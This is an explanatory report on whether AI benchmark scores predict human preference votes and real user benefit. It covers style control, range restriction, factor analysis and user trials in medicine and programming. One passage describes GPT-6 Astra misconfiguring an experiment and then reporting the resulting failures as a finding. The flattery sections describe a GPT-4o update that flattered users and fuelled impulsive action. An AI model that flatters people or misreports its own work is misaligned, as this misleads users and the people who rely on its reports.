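Longer answers don't account for all of the gains. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points, although its answers stayed about the same length.

The correlation of −0.19 is weak evidence. Each rating was uncertain by about 40 or 50 points in both rounds, so the rating changes were often smaller than their margins of error. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The result does rule out the idea that benchmark gains reliably produced matching gains with users, at least for changes this small.

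The relation between the scores and the ratings themselves also weakened. The table uses ratings without style control. Except for overall progress, the round-two figures are calculated from rounded published scores and ratings, so they are approximate.

| Benchmark | ρ, round one | ρ, round two |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| SciCode | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.1 |
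| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Overall progress, 12 benchmarks | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| HMMT | −0.30 | 0.4 |

SciCode and GPQA looked like good proxies for people's preferences in round one, but not in round two, ten days later. GPQA's success in round one was probably due in part to formatting. Its two lowest scorers often left out the answer line, and people happened to rate those two models poorly as well. In round two, the MiniMax-trained model left out the line in 1,435 of 1,584 answers and scored 4.7, yet people rated it third of the ten models.

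HMMT moved the other way, from a negative correlation to a positive one. It has only 33 problems, and most of the models solved fewer than five, so neither correlation is very informative. With so few models, even the fall in overall progress from 0.73 to 0.19 could be due to chance.

WildBench held up best, with a round-two correlation of 0.79 with the style-controlled ratings. Judging by the published intervals, about a third of the variation in those ratings was noise from the limited number of votes, so even a perfect proxy would have reached only about 0.8.

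### A general ability factor

Benchmarks that look nothing like a chat can still correlate with human ratings, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, g, lay behind them. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to language models. In its simplest form, it describes the score of model i on benchmark j as

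score(i, j) = λ(j)·g(i) + e(i, j)

Here g(i) is the model's general ability, λ(j) is the benchmark's loading (how closely its scores follow that ability), and e(i, j) is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. Human ratings can have a loading too. If all the quantities are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between a benchmark and the ratings is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

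A correlation of about the size RSI Arena found in round one can thus arise when benchmark scores and people's votes both depend on the models' general ability but have nothing else in common. Such a benchmark would help a developer separate strong models from weak ones. But if two models had equal general ability, its scores wouldn't help predict which one people would prefer.

There is plenty of evidence for such a factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

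It is less clear what the factor represents. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical summary of correlated scores from a single cause that produces them. Recent models do better than early ones at everything, so analyzing them together would create a general factor even if each skill had improved for separate reasons. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the factor, and adjusting for it reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to about 60%.

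Model size has a similar effect among older open models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for parameter count. The remaining correlation suggests that general ability is more than size, although differences in training data and methods could also produce it.

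The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained for long reasoning began to appear. The later group contained four models, so this is weak evidence. The Muse-trained model in RSI Arena, which excelled at mathematics but got poor ratings, fits this pattern.

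### Thirteen models, eight skills

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe models with more than a single factor. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis to reduce the scores to eight "skills", including general language understanding, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. For the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average of a model's eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with its rating.

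The team recalculated the correlation with each model left out in turn and got an average of 0.722, so no single model was responsible for the result. This check doesn't test whether the method can predict a new model's rating, because each repetition only measured the correlation for the remaining 12 models.

A plain average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86. Averaging the skills probably did worse because it gives a narrow skill, such as social and ethical judgement, as much weight as general language understanding, which many of the tasks drew on. The best single task, HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached about 0.97. But the team picked it from 44 tasks after seeing the ratings, so some of its lead over the average is probably luck.

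Maimon and colleagues see the plain average's success as a sign that Arena voters reward a narrow set of abilities. Models with better general language understanding and specialist knowledge tended to get higher ratings, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to ratings. They attribute this to voters favouring fluent, confident answers over qualities that take effort to check. That is plausible, but the data don't rule out the simpler possibility that voters seldom asked questions that needed numerical precision or graduate-level reasoning.

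The skill scores may be more useful for describing models than for ranking them. Two models with almost identical Arena ratings, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different skill profiles. Someone choosing a model for legal documents would want to know about that difference even if the average Arena visitor had no preference between them.

### Why correlations shrink among similar models

Because of range restriction, a benchmark can have a high correlation with human ratings across a whole leaderboard and still be of little help in choosing between the best models on it. The effect follows from how a correlation is calculated. Suppose that ratings rise with benchmark scores along a straight line, with some scatter:

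rating = a + b·score + e

The term e covers everything the benchmark misses, such as tone or layout. Let s be the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the scores and t that of e. The correlation is then

r = b·s / √(b²s² + t²)

Now compare only models with similar scores, so that the spread shrinks from s to u·s, where u is less than 1. The slope b and the scatter t stay the same. Writing the new correlation in terms of the old one gives

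r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is 0.9 and the spread falls to a quarter of its original value, the numerator is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The denominator is √(1 − 0.81 + 0.0625 × 0.81) = √0.241 ≈ 0.49. The new correlation is 0.225 / 0.49, or about 0.46.

| Remaining spread of scores | r = 0.9 becomes | r = 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| one quarter | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| one tenth | 0.20 | 0.10 |

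If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.46 lowers pairwise ranking accuracy from about 86% to 65%. This can happen simply because the models' scores are closer together, even though the benchmark is no worse. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each point is worth 5 rating points, differences in score account for a spread of 100 rating points, and everything else adds a scatter of about 48. If the scores are four times closer together, they account for a spread of only 25 rating points, but the scatter is still 48. The fifteen highest-rated models on Arena's leaderboard of 22 November were within 34 points of each other, so a scatter that large could easily reverse their order.

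*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that raw accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow band of ability. It also found that all five benchmarks it examined item by item were most informative about models below the top tenth of their range. Benchmarks are therefore often worst at separating the strongest models, which developers most want to compare.

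Conversely, adding a few old, weak models to a comparison widens the spread and raises the correlation, but doesn't make the benchmark any better at separating the new ones. A published correlation is therefore useful to a developer only if it comes from models about as close in quality as the ones the developer is choosing between.

Range restriction probably explains part of the fall in correlation from 0.73 to 0.19 between the two rounds of RSI Arena. The standard deviation of the ratings without style control fell from 97 points to 47 as the weakest models caught up, though the spread in benchmark progress didn't narrow. Applied to the ratings, the range restriction formula predicts a drop to about 0.46, roughly half of the actual fall. But the formula describes a comparison that leaves out the extreme models, and here the models themselves changed. The DeepSeek-trained model went from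 last of the ten to first without style control, while its benchmark progress rose only from 41% to 45%.

A smaller spread in the ratings also can't explain why some benchmarks did so much better than others. In each round, all 20 benchmarks were run on the same ten models and compared with the same human ratings. Yet in round one, WildBench's scores matched the ratings almost perfectly, while those of MMLU-Pro, which has more than ten times as many questions, barely matched them. The number of questions mattered less than the type of task and the scoring method.

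## Which features of an answer move people's judgements?

A test with an answer key can predict votes only as far as voters reward correct answers. Voters also respond to an answer's length, layout and tone, whether it agrees with them, and whether the model attempted the question. Factors outside the answer also affect votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that started with a single model and then turned into a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both effects with a method that its researchers first applied to length and formatting.

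### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced that method, style control, to explain why a small model such as GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. (LMSYS was the research group behind Arena at the time.) For every vote, a program counts four things in each answer: tokens, headers, lists and stretches of bold text. It turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

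d = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

The division is there because 20 extra tokens are a lot in a short answer and almost nothing in a long one. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, d is 0.33, and for 520 and 500 tokens it is 0.02. The program then rescales each d so that its standard deviation across all votes is 1. The four rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, join the ratings in the Bradley–Terry model:

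P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(k(a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The constant k is ln(10)/400, which makes this the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula when all four style terms are zero. The program fits the four coefficients γ and the ratings together, using the same method. The adjusted ratings then give the chance that A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

A small example shows how the fit separates the effect of length from everything else. Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times. In 500 battles their answers are equally long, and A wins 275 (55%). In the other 500, A's answer is twice as long, and A wins 335 (67%). Overall A wins 61% of the votes, a lead of 78 rating points, but its 55% at equal length is a lead of only 35. The fit attributes the difference to length, so A's adjusted lead is 35 points.

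Similarly, in RSI Arena's first round, Huang and colleagues found that NVIDIA Instruct scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model, from GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. With style control, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

### How far the rankings moved

Length mattered most in Arena's 2024 votes, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models were equally rated, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on the relative scale, would win 56% of votes, the same advantage as 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031, so the same increase in any one of them would add less than one percentage point to an answer's share of votes.

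Of the 20 models LMSYS listed, five kept their overall rank after the full adjustment and five moved by at least five places. Models can share a rank when the votes don't separate them.

| Model | Rank, no adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
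| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

An adjusted ranking depends on which features the analyst counts as style. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the adjustment covered only formatting, but six when it also covered length. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, so when length is left out, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect (the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111).

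Style control has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. In 140,000 conversations from that spring and summer, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the coefficients fairly stable over time. They differ more between sites. Huang and colleagues fitted the same four terms to their own votes in October 2026 (95% intervals in brackets):

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round one | RSI Arena, round two |
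|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

The individual coefficients vary considerably between the two rounds, but their total barely changes. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 66% of votes in round one and 67% in round two, compared with 58% on Arena in 2024. About a thousand votes are enough to show that people preferred longer, more formatted answers, but it is much harder to tell which of those features they preferred.

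Longer answers also won more often on a third site. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that interrupt ordinary chats on the company's own platform. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

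### Errors that voters pass over

Style control covers only features that a program can count. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many more. They took about 5,200 Arena conversations from 2023 in which the visitor had picked a winner, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate both answers on 28 properties, such as politeness, humour, factual errors and admitting limits. They added word count as a twenty-ninth property and recorded which answer had more of each. They then used logistic regression to estimate the chance that an answer would win if it had more of one property and the two answers were otherwise equal.

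| The winning answer has fewer | Visitors | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 63% | 76% |
| moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| minor errors | 49% | 50% |

Visitors judged answers with severe errors more harshly, but less severe errors had little effect on their judgements. GPT-4-Turbo appears stricter, but it also marked the errors, so part of the difference may be due to its judgements agreeing with its own error labels.

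When visitors had stated an opinion, they most rewarded answers that supported it. Developers call such support sycophancy and consider it a weakness. Admitting limits was among the three least popular properties in all nine groups of questions that Li and colleagues chart. That dislike may be partly reasonable, since a model that admits it can't do something usually hasn't done what the visitor asked.

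Voters might overlook an error because they don't mind it or don't notice it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives evidence that they often don't notice. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller set themselves.

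| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious answers were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages come from roughly 60 answers per instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the 22-point gap between the two groups in the last row is too large for that.

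Asking people about accuracy separately from quality doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't change whether the statements were true. Their overall impression of an answer had apparently influenced their individual ratings.

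Refusing a reasonable request lowered a separate group's overall scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation alone doesn't establish whether confidence made answers seem better or better answers sounded more confident.

Both experiments used models from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but checking a confident answer probably takes as much effort now as it did then.

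### Different tasks and different judges

The features that matter also depend on the request. In casual conversation, the visitors in Li and colleagues' data rewarded length above all, while on factual questions they cared most about avoiding severe errors. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared three tasks with a method called PROFILE. It takes pairs of answers and counts how often the preferred one has more of some factor (C) and how often it has less (D). With T for ties, the factor's score is

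(C − D) / (C + D + T)

If there are no ties, a score of 0.6 means the preferred answer had more of the factor in 80% of pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the factors most strongly linked to people's preferences were whether the summary kept the original's intent (0.596) and its level of formality (0.594). People slightly disliked words that weren't in the original (−0.167). For replies to academics' questions, the top factor was whether the reply addressed the core of the question. Different people judged each task, so some of the difference between the tasks may come from the judges.

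When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write summaries deserving each score from 1 to 5, the summaries meant to score higher were almost always longer (0.978). People did not give length such priority in their choices.

Arena also noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. After noticing this, it made ratings unadjusted for style the default on its search leaderboard in August 2025.

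LLM judges add a further complication, because they may not weigh these features as people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six judges with visitors' votes on 5,000 Arena prompts. They modelled a judge's score as

judge's score = β·(people's score) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

where each x is the difference between two answers on some feature. If a judge weighs a feature as people do, its γ is zero. Three features differed significantly, and they did so for all six judges:

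| Feature | Range of γ across six judges | Who values it more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | visitors |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | visitors |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | LLM judges |

GPT-4.1 came closest to the visitors. But when people would like two answers equally, one standard deviation of extra length cut the odds of GPT-4.1 favouring the longer answer by about 40%.

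This goes against the common complaint that LLM judges favour long answers too much. They may well favour them, but Arena's visitors did so more strongly, so correcting a judge for a supposed length bias could move its verdicts further from people's. On technical prompts alone, Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences, but they had fewer of these prompts and so were less likely to detect any.

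### Bias or quality?

Researchers can read the length and formatting coefficients as a measure of bias. If readers reward length and formatting for their own sake, a developer can gain rating points without meaningfully improving the model, and style control removes those points. The assertiveness experiment supports this reading, because tone alone changed how many errors people found. The case of OpenAI's o3 on Scale AI's site also supports it. The programming interface for o3 often returned text without formatting marks, so users saw a plain block where other models had headings and lists. The missing formatting was no evidence that o3 knew less, but adjusting for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth.

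A longer answer may contain the worked step or example that the reader needed, and headings may help the reader find it. In that case, subtracting the effect of length also removes real quality from the score. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it better.

Loading time is the clearest example of why not every such coefficient should be treated as a bias. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. The company suggests that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Slower models may have written better answers, for instance. Adjusting for loading time alone still moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh.

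Two results from RSI Arena also fit the view that length reflects quality. In round two, the DeepSeek-trained model's answers became much longer and its rating rose sharply, and the large gain remained after style control. If the extra text had been padding, the adjustment should have removed much of the gain, so the longer answers probably contained more of what people had asked for. In round one, benchmark progress matched the adjusted ratings no better than the unadjusted ones. If length were only noise unrelated to ability, adjusting for it should have raised the correlation. Both results are weak evidence, though, because they come from only ten models.

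A developer who wants to know which model people would choose as it stands needs the unadjusted rating. The adjusted rating is more useful to a developer who can easily change the length and layout of a model's answers and wants to compare models on everything else. In round two, for example, Huang and colleagues ran 65 extra battles between NVIDIA Instruct and the Astra-trained model. People preferred Instruct in 39 and the Astra-trained model in 18, yet the adjusted ratings were nearly level, at 1,061 and 1,054.

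### Why more votes would not settle it

Suppose that one standard deviation of extra length adds c to the log-odds of winning because people simply like long answers, and adds q because longer answers tend to be better. The votes reveal only the sum:

γ = c + q

Arena's coefficient of 0.249 could come entirely from voters liking length (c = 0.249, q = 0) or entirely from longer answers being better (c = 0, q = 0.249). Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes would not distinguish them. In the example of models A and B, the 335 wins with longer answers could come from voters who like length or from a model whose answers are longer when they are better.

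Adding more features to the model doesn't help, because each new coefficient is just as ambiguous. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. They concede that a positive tone and a good answer may go together for reasons the votes don't show.

An experiment could separate c from q by changing an answer's style but not its content. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of this kind in 2024. This is easiest with formatting, because a program can strip the headings and bold type from an answer, and people can compare the two versions in random order. The words are identical, so any preference must come from the layout. About 500 votes would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as Arena's 2024 length coefficient, but detecting one as small as the coefficient for lists would take more than 30,000.

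Length is harder to test, because cutting words usually cuts content. An experiment would need a short answer, a version padded with text that adds no information, and a version extended to the same length with relevant facts or steps. Comparing the padded answer with the short one would measure how much people prefer length itself, and comparing the extended answer with the padded one would measure how much they value the added content. Experts would have to confirm that the padding added no information.

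In a simpler test, Li and colleagues instructed four models to show either the properties that judges liked most or those they liked least, and two of the researchers compared the answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 80 prompts. Asking for the popular properties gained a model at most three extra wins, while asking for the unpopular ones cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's wins from 19 to 3. It was apparently much easier to make answers less appealing than more appealing, but each instruction changed content along with style, so the test can't separate their effects.

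Even a clean experiment might not explain why people preferred the version with headings. They might like how headings look, or they might have found what they needed sooner. To tell these apart, the experimenter would also have to measure how quickly and accurately readers could use the answer.

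## Does a model that people rate highly help them more?

A vote records which answer someone liked better, but not whether either answer helped them do anything. Developers often treat three different quantities as one: a model's task score, its perceived usefulness (how helpful people say it is) and its measured benefit, which is what people gain by having the model:

benefit = average result with the model − average result without it

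The result might be a correct medical decision or the time saved on a programming task. Nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without a model, so experimenters estimate the two averages by assigning people or tasks at random. If they only want to know which of two models helps more, they can leave out the group without a model, since its average cancels when they subtract one model's benefit from the other's. But then they can't tell whether either model helped.

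It is tempting to reason that if scores predict ratings and ratings predict benefit, scores must predict benefit. Correlations don't work like that. If the first correlation is r and the second is q, the correlation between scores and benefit can be as low as

r·q − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

When r and q are both 0.7, close to the best overall figure from RSI Arena, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. A benchmark could therefore have a correlation of 0.7 with ratings, and ratings a correlation of 0.7 with benefit, even if the benchmark did not predict benefit at all. If both correlations were 0.9, the correlation between the benchmark and benefit could still be as low as 0.62.

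### Good medical scores, no better decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested directly whether a model's knowledge reaches its users. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

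The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

The models did well when they received the full scenario and answered the questions themselves, at least on naming conditions:

| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
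|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the same models did much worse. In each group using a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of model users' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's did.

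Some of the loss happened because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Further loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking suggestions at random.

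A developer could not have predicted this from benchmark results alone. The team scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the questions when participants' success rates were below 20%, and the two measures were largely uncorrelated across scenarios. Replacing the participants with a language model playing a patient didn't predict their results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

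These comparisons are between scenarios, and three models are too few to establish whether a model with a higher exam score helps people more. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient. But the control group had no more reason to try and did at least as well.

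### Programmers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about how much a model has helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, mostly a code editor with a Claude model built in.

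| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time taken |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers could predict reasonably well how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They misjudged how AI affected those times, perhaps because nobody who finishes a task with AI sees how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

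The slowdown came from an unusual setting. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say the tools could well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The experiment also compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show that people would misrank two models. If the programmers had overestimated every model by the same 39 percentage points, they would still have ranked the models correctly.

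METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers kept out of the experiment the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to "no AI". A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Programmers believed in the tools so strongly that their choices made the measured effect unreliable. The first experiment is still good evidence that people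 can misjudge the effect of AI on their work, but it is now weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers down.

Speed is also only one kind of benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from the time saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but the dashboard may not be worth much if the researcher would never have bothered to build it without AI. According to the publisher O'Reilly, respondents put their gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reported estimates have the same weakness as the programmers' estimates in 2025.

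An older experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did compare models with each other. In it, 243 programmers worked on coding tasks with seven models, which either completed code as the programmers typed or answered questions in a chat. Models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive, although big gaps in score did not bring equally big gaps in productivity. Signs of the programmers' preferences, such as how often they accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, did not track their productivity.

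In this case, the benchmark was a better guide to how much the models helped than users' judgments were. The result covers only seven models, and people accept a suggestion more quickly and with less thought than they compare two full answers. But it is evidence against the common assumption that when benchmarks and people disagree, the people must be closer to what matters.

### Level on benchmarks, apart at work

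A third option, between a benchmark and a trial with users, is to give models real work and have people who know the job grade it. Epoch AI, a research institute, first tested whether models could do the job of one of its researchers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this to tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. They graded the results against the standards Epoch sets for its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

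In October 2026, graders gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the same score of 65%. The models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the successors of both models a month later. The two again stood roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard on any task.

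One possible explanation is that an index hides differences between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on mathematics but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the two models tied on Epoch's work.

The mistakes in the October round suggest another explanation. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Benchmark items usually come with a working set-up, so they rarely test whether a model notices when its own set-up is broken.

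The 17-point gap comes from one employer and probably from few tasks. The October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With that number, large differences on three or four tasks would be enough to produce such a gap. How much the gap matters to an employer is also unclear. Hong and colleagues point out that a 65% score is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. The same is true at 82%. The benefit may come mostly when a model can do a task acceptably. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, Epoch dropped that task from the test and started automating it.

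The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, counts only work that human evaluators judge at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard 15.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A test like this can't distinguish between two models that both fall just short of the standard, but its score comes closer to measuring what a client would pay for.

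### Flattery

So far, perceived usefulness has been an unreliable sign of benefit. People can also rate a model as more useful when it is worse for them, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

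The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It completed the launch on 25 April, began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later called the launch the wrong decision. Neither the automatic tests nor the user ratings had revealed the problem with flattery.

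Arena's visitors in 2023 already preferred answers that supported their stated opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether people would also choose an answer that agreed with a misconception over one that corrected it. People usually preferred the correction, but both they and reward models chose the well-written sycophantic answer often enough to matter.

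A later study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also measured how flattery affected people. It included two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat model. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

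Whether this counts as harm depends partly on who was right in each conflict, and the researchers measured people's intentions, not their later actions. Even so, training on those ratings would have pushed the model towards the behaviour that left people less willing to make up.

### Which questions people bring

A model can help only with the questions that people decide to give it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make that decision. They told people whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked what they expected on a different question. From about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in consistent ways that a program can learn to predict. For example, someone who sees a correct answer to a hard physics question may reasonably expect correct arithmetic.

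Language models often don't perform as people expect. The researchers used their predictions of people's beliefs to work out which questions people would give each model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than weaker ones.

Suppose, for example, that half of all questions look easy and half look hard, and people give the model only the ones that look easy.

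| | Correct, looks easy | Correct, looks hard | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Model B | 96% | 64% | 80% |

Model A scores ten points higher than model B on the benchmark, but people who rely on model B get a third as many wrong answers as people who rely on model A. Model B's mistakes do little harm because they occur on questions where people already expect them. A benchmark that weights every question equally can't measure this difference, and neither can a vote on a single answer, because the voter doesn't see how the model answers the next question.

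### When satisfaction is the benefit

Much of what people want from chat models has no correct result to measure. Someone who asks for a wedding speech and loves the draft has got most of what they wanted, as has someone who wants company on a lonely evening and feels better afterwards. In such cases perceived usefulness is a large part of the benefit, so we would need a very good reason to overrule it with an outside measure.

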